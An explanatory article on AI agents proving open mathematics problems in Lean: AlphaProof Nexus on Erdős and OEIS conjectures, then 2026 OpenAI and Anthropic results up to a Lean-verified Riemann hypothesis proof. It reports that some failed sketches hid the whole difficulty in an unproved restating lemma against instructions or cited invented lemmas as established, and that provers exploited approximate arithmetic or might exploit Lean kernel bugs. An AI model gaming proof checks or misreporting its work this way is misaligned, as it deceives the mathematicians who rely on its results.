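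The method fails only if some new number $n$ would complete both a red row, with spacing $r$, and a blue row, with spacing $b$. Each row must already include one of the added numbers, so $r$ and $b$ are both less than $k$. But then $n - rb$ lies $b$ steps back along the red row and $r$ steps back along the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible. Bloom pointed out that the same argument works when the row length is different for each colour.

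A second test used the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference where contributors also record conjectures. Gemini picked 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, avoiding famous ones and favouring those that looked suitable for automated proof, and translated them into Lean. A change in the Lean version eliminated eight, and agent D proved 44 of the remaining 492. The count includes only conjectures that people had not proved before and whose Lean statements passed a manual review. The 9% success rate is higher than on the Erdős problems, but Gemini had chosen conjectures that looked easier.

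### Wrong statements and failed attempts

Some Lean statements did not match what the mathematicians had meant. Problem 741, for example, asks about sets of positive "density". The first Lean version used natural density, which exists only if the share of numbers up to $N$ that belong to the set converges as $N$ grows. After the agent disproved that version, Bloom suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved the corrected statement. Problem 125 needed a similar correction. For the OEIS conjectures, the agent had to prove that each Lean definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence before the search started, which catches many bad translations.

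Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at the highest-rated sketches for a sample of problems that the agent failed to solve. Often, despite instructions not to, the agent had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent had invented but described as established results. A language model that ranks sketches can miss both faults, but Lean does not accept these sketches as complete proofs, because the lemmas are still unproved.

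### Use by mathematicians

According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi was the first research mathematician to work with the system, and he helped choose problems and check the solutions. Others used it in their own fields. In optimisation, the agent chose an algorithm's settings and proved a guarantee for it at the same time, improving the known rate at which the error shrinks. In algebraic geometry, it solved two of four open problems. One of them, open for about 15 years, asked whether certain sequences are always log-concave, meaning that the square of each term is at least the product of its neighbours.

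A problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green needed more human help. The agent first solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample based on a group with three elements. The researchers stated in Lean that this counterexample works, and the agent proved it.

The mathematicians who worked with DeepMind, several of them co-authors, said that even failed attempts improved their understanding of a problem. Because Lean had checked the finished parts of a sketch, they could concentrate on the gaps. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the successes came mostly in combinatorics, optimisation and number theory, where Lean's library is mature, and that most Erdős problems remained out of reach.

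### Which parts of the agent mattered

DeepMind chose agent D for the main run because it had done best on competition problems, and later ran the other three agents on the nine solved problems. It ran agents A and B as 100 separate copies per problem, then grouped the copies to estimate what groups of up to ten would achieve. If ten copies run in parallel and one finds a proof when each has used $20, the proof costs $200. Agents C and D had ten attempts at each problem, with ten copies working together on each attempt.

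Agent A solved all nine problems, which surprised the team. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the other four problems in the main comparison. AlphaProof's help made little difference on most problems, although agent B was cheaper than agent A on problem 125 and the second part of problem 12.

Three further tests separate the language model's contribution from the rest.

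- AlphaProof's tree search on its own, with about 64 TPU-hours per problem, solved none of the nine.
- Agent A solved none with either of two smaller Gemini models, even with 100 copies and 24 hours.
- Giving one of those smaller models access to AlphaProof did not help either.

A strong language model therefore seems to have been necessary for these problems, and AlphaProof could not make up for a weak one. But the test of AlphaProof alone was limited because it left out test-time reinforcement learning, which takes about 500 TPU-days per problem, nearly 190 times as many chip-hours as the search had here.

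The shared database helped only when several copies used it at once. A single copy that took its starting points from the database did worse than the plain loop, which continues from its last file. Three or six copies were more efficient than ten on the easier problems but did not beat ten on the hardest.

The comparison is biased because it covers only problems that agent D had already solved. Nobody knows how many of the other 344 the basic agent would have solved. The reported costs leave out those 344 failures, so they understate the total cost of finding the nine solutions. Costs also varied a lot from run to run. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the full agent's advantage on hard problems to shrink as language models improve.

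### General models and famous problems

In the same month as the AlphaProof Nexus paper, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a much better-known Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The construction came from algebraic number theory, a distant field. OpenAI then measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, includes new bounds on sphere packing and error-correcting codes, as well as a construction that settles a central question in group theory.

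On 8 September OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop singularities. Whether they can was one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model found the result, and that Lean has checked it.

A Lean check covers only the Lean proof, however. According to the newsletter issue *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Readers of the written argument therefore can't rely on Lean having checked its steps.

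In October OpenAI released 377 results. Torres reports that most came from a single prompt, and that by mid-November nobody had run the full set of recommended Lean checks on many of them. A single prompt means that no mathematician guided the system step by step, but the system may have used either one long chain of reasoning or thousands of agents, as with Navier–Stokes.

**The Unique Games Conjecture.** A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which almost none can. If the conjecture is true, the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are the best that any fast algorithm can find, unless P = NP. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October, with a version in Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*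 (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, sees a completely new construction in the proof. OpenAI seems not to have disclosed whether the model used a tree search or trained on the problem.

The **local smoothing** conjecture, from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. AlphaEvolve had worked on a finite version of that problem. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI says that its models found the proof on 18 October and that the Lean version was ready the next day. Formalising a long proof used to take people months or years. OpenAI seems to have published nothing about search or special training for this result either.

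**The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** The problem 3-SAT asks whether one can set $n$ true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition looks like "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. Known methods were faster, but their exponents still grew in proportion to $n$, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could avoid this. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's version came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

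Neither company seems to have said whether its model used tree search or trained on 3-SAT. The result is a new algorithm, like those AlphaTensor looked for, but the model probably found it in a very different way. AlphaTensor could score each algorithm by counting its multiplications. There is no such score for a claim about how running time grows for every $n$, so the model had to find an argument that covers all cases.

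### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which equals $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ when $s$ is greater than 1 and extends to complex numbers. Its zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis says, every zero has real part 1/2. Lean's library states it in a few lines:

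```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In August Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The company did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, because Claude's attempts to write it out for people ran to more than 250,000 pages.

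Alpöge's note, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the fullest account of how any of the autumn's results was obtained. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

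His one example concerns an argument by Stepanov, on which the proof is based. Stepanov's argument proves an easier analogue of the hypothesis by counting repeated roots, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root. Claude suggested imitating one with a long chain of theta lifts, a tool from modern number theory, and proposed $\sqrt X$ as the length of the chain when counting primes up to $X$. The timeline in the note begins on 6 October, with a related announcement from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November.

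The passages Mowshowitz quotes describe a mathematician steering a general model, and mention neither a tree search nor training on the problem. This is closer to how Green's problem was solved than to AlphaProof's search, although Claude supplied far more of the argument.

Nobody had read the proof when the checking began, so everything depended on Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct, on the basis of four checks:

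1. The statement is right. It was already in Lean's library, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people did this and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, all accepted it.

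The fourth check mattered more than it would have a year earlier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an agent do this without being asked, but he had just built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. The community ran it on Alpöge's proof. A similar problem had arisen in HyperTree Proof Search, when the model exploited approximate arithmetic.

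Mathematicians disagreed more about the proof's value than about its correctness. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics is about the question "why?", and "this doesn't answer it at all". He also found nonsensical statements in the four-page note. According to Torres, Aaronson expected that extracting the ideas from the code would take years. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively soon.

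On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft attempting the same problem, which Alessandro Masullo of Stanford had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had reported problems in it that they found with the help of AI models.
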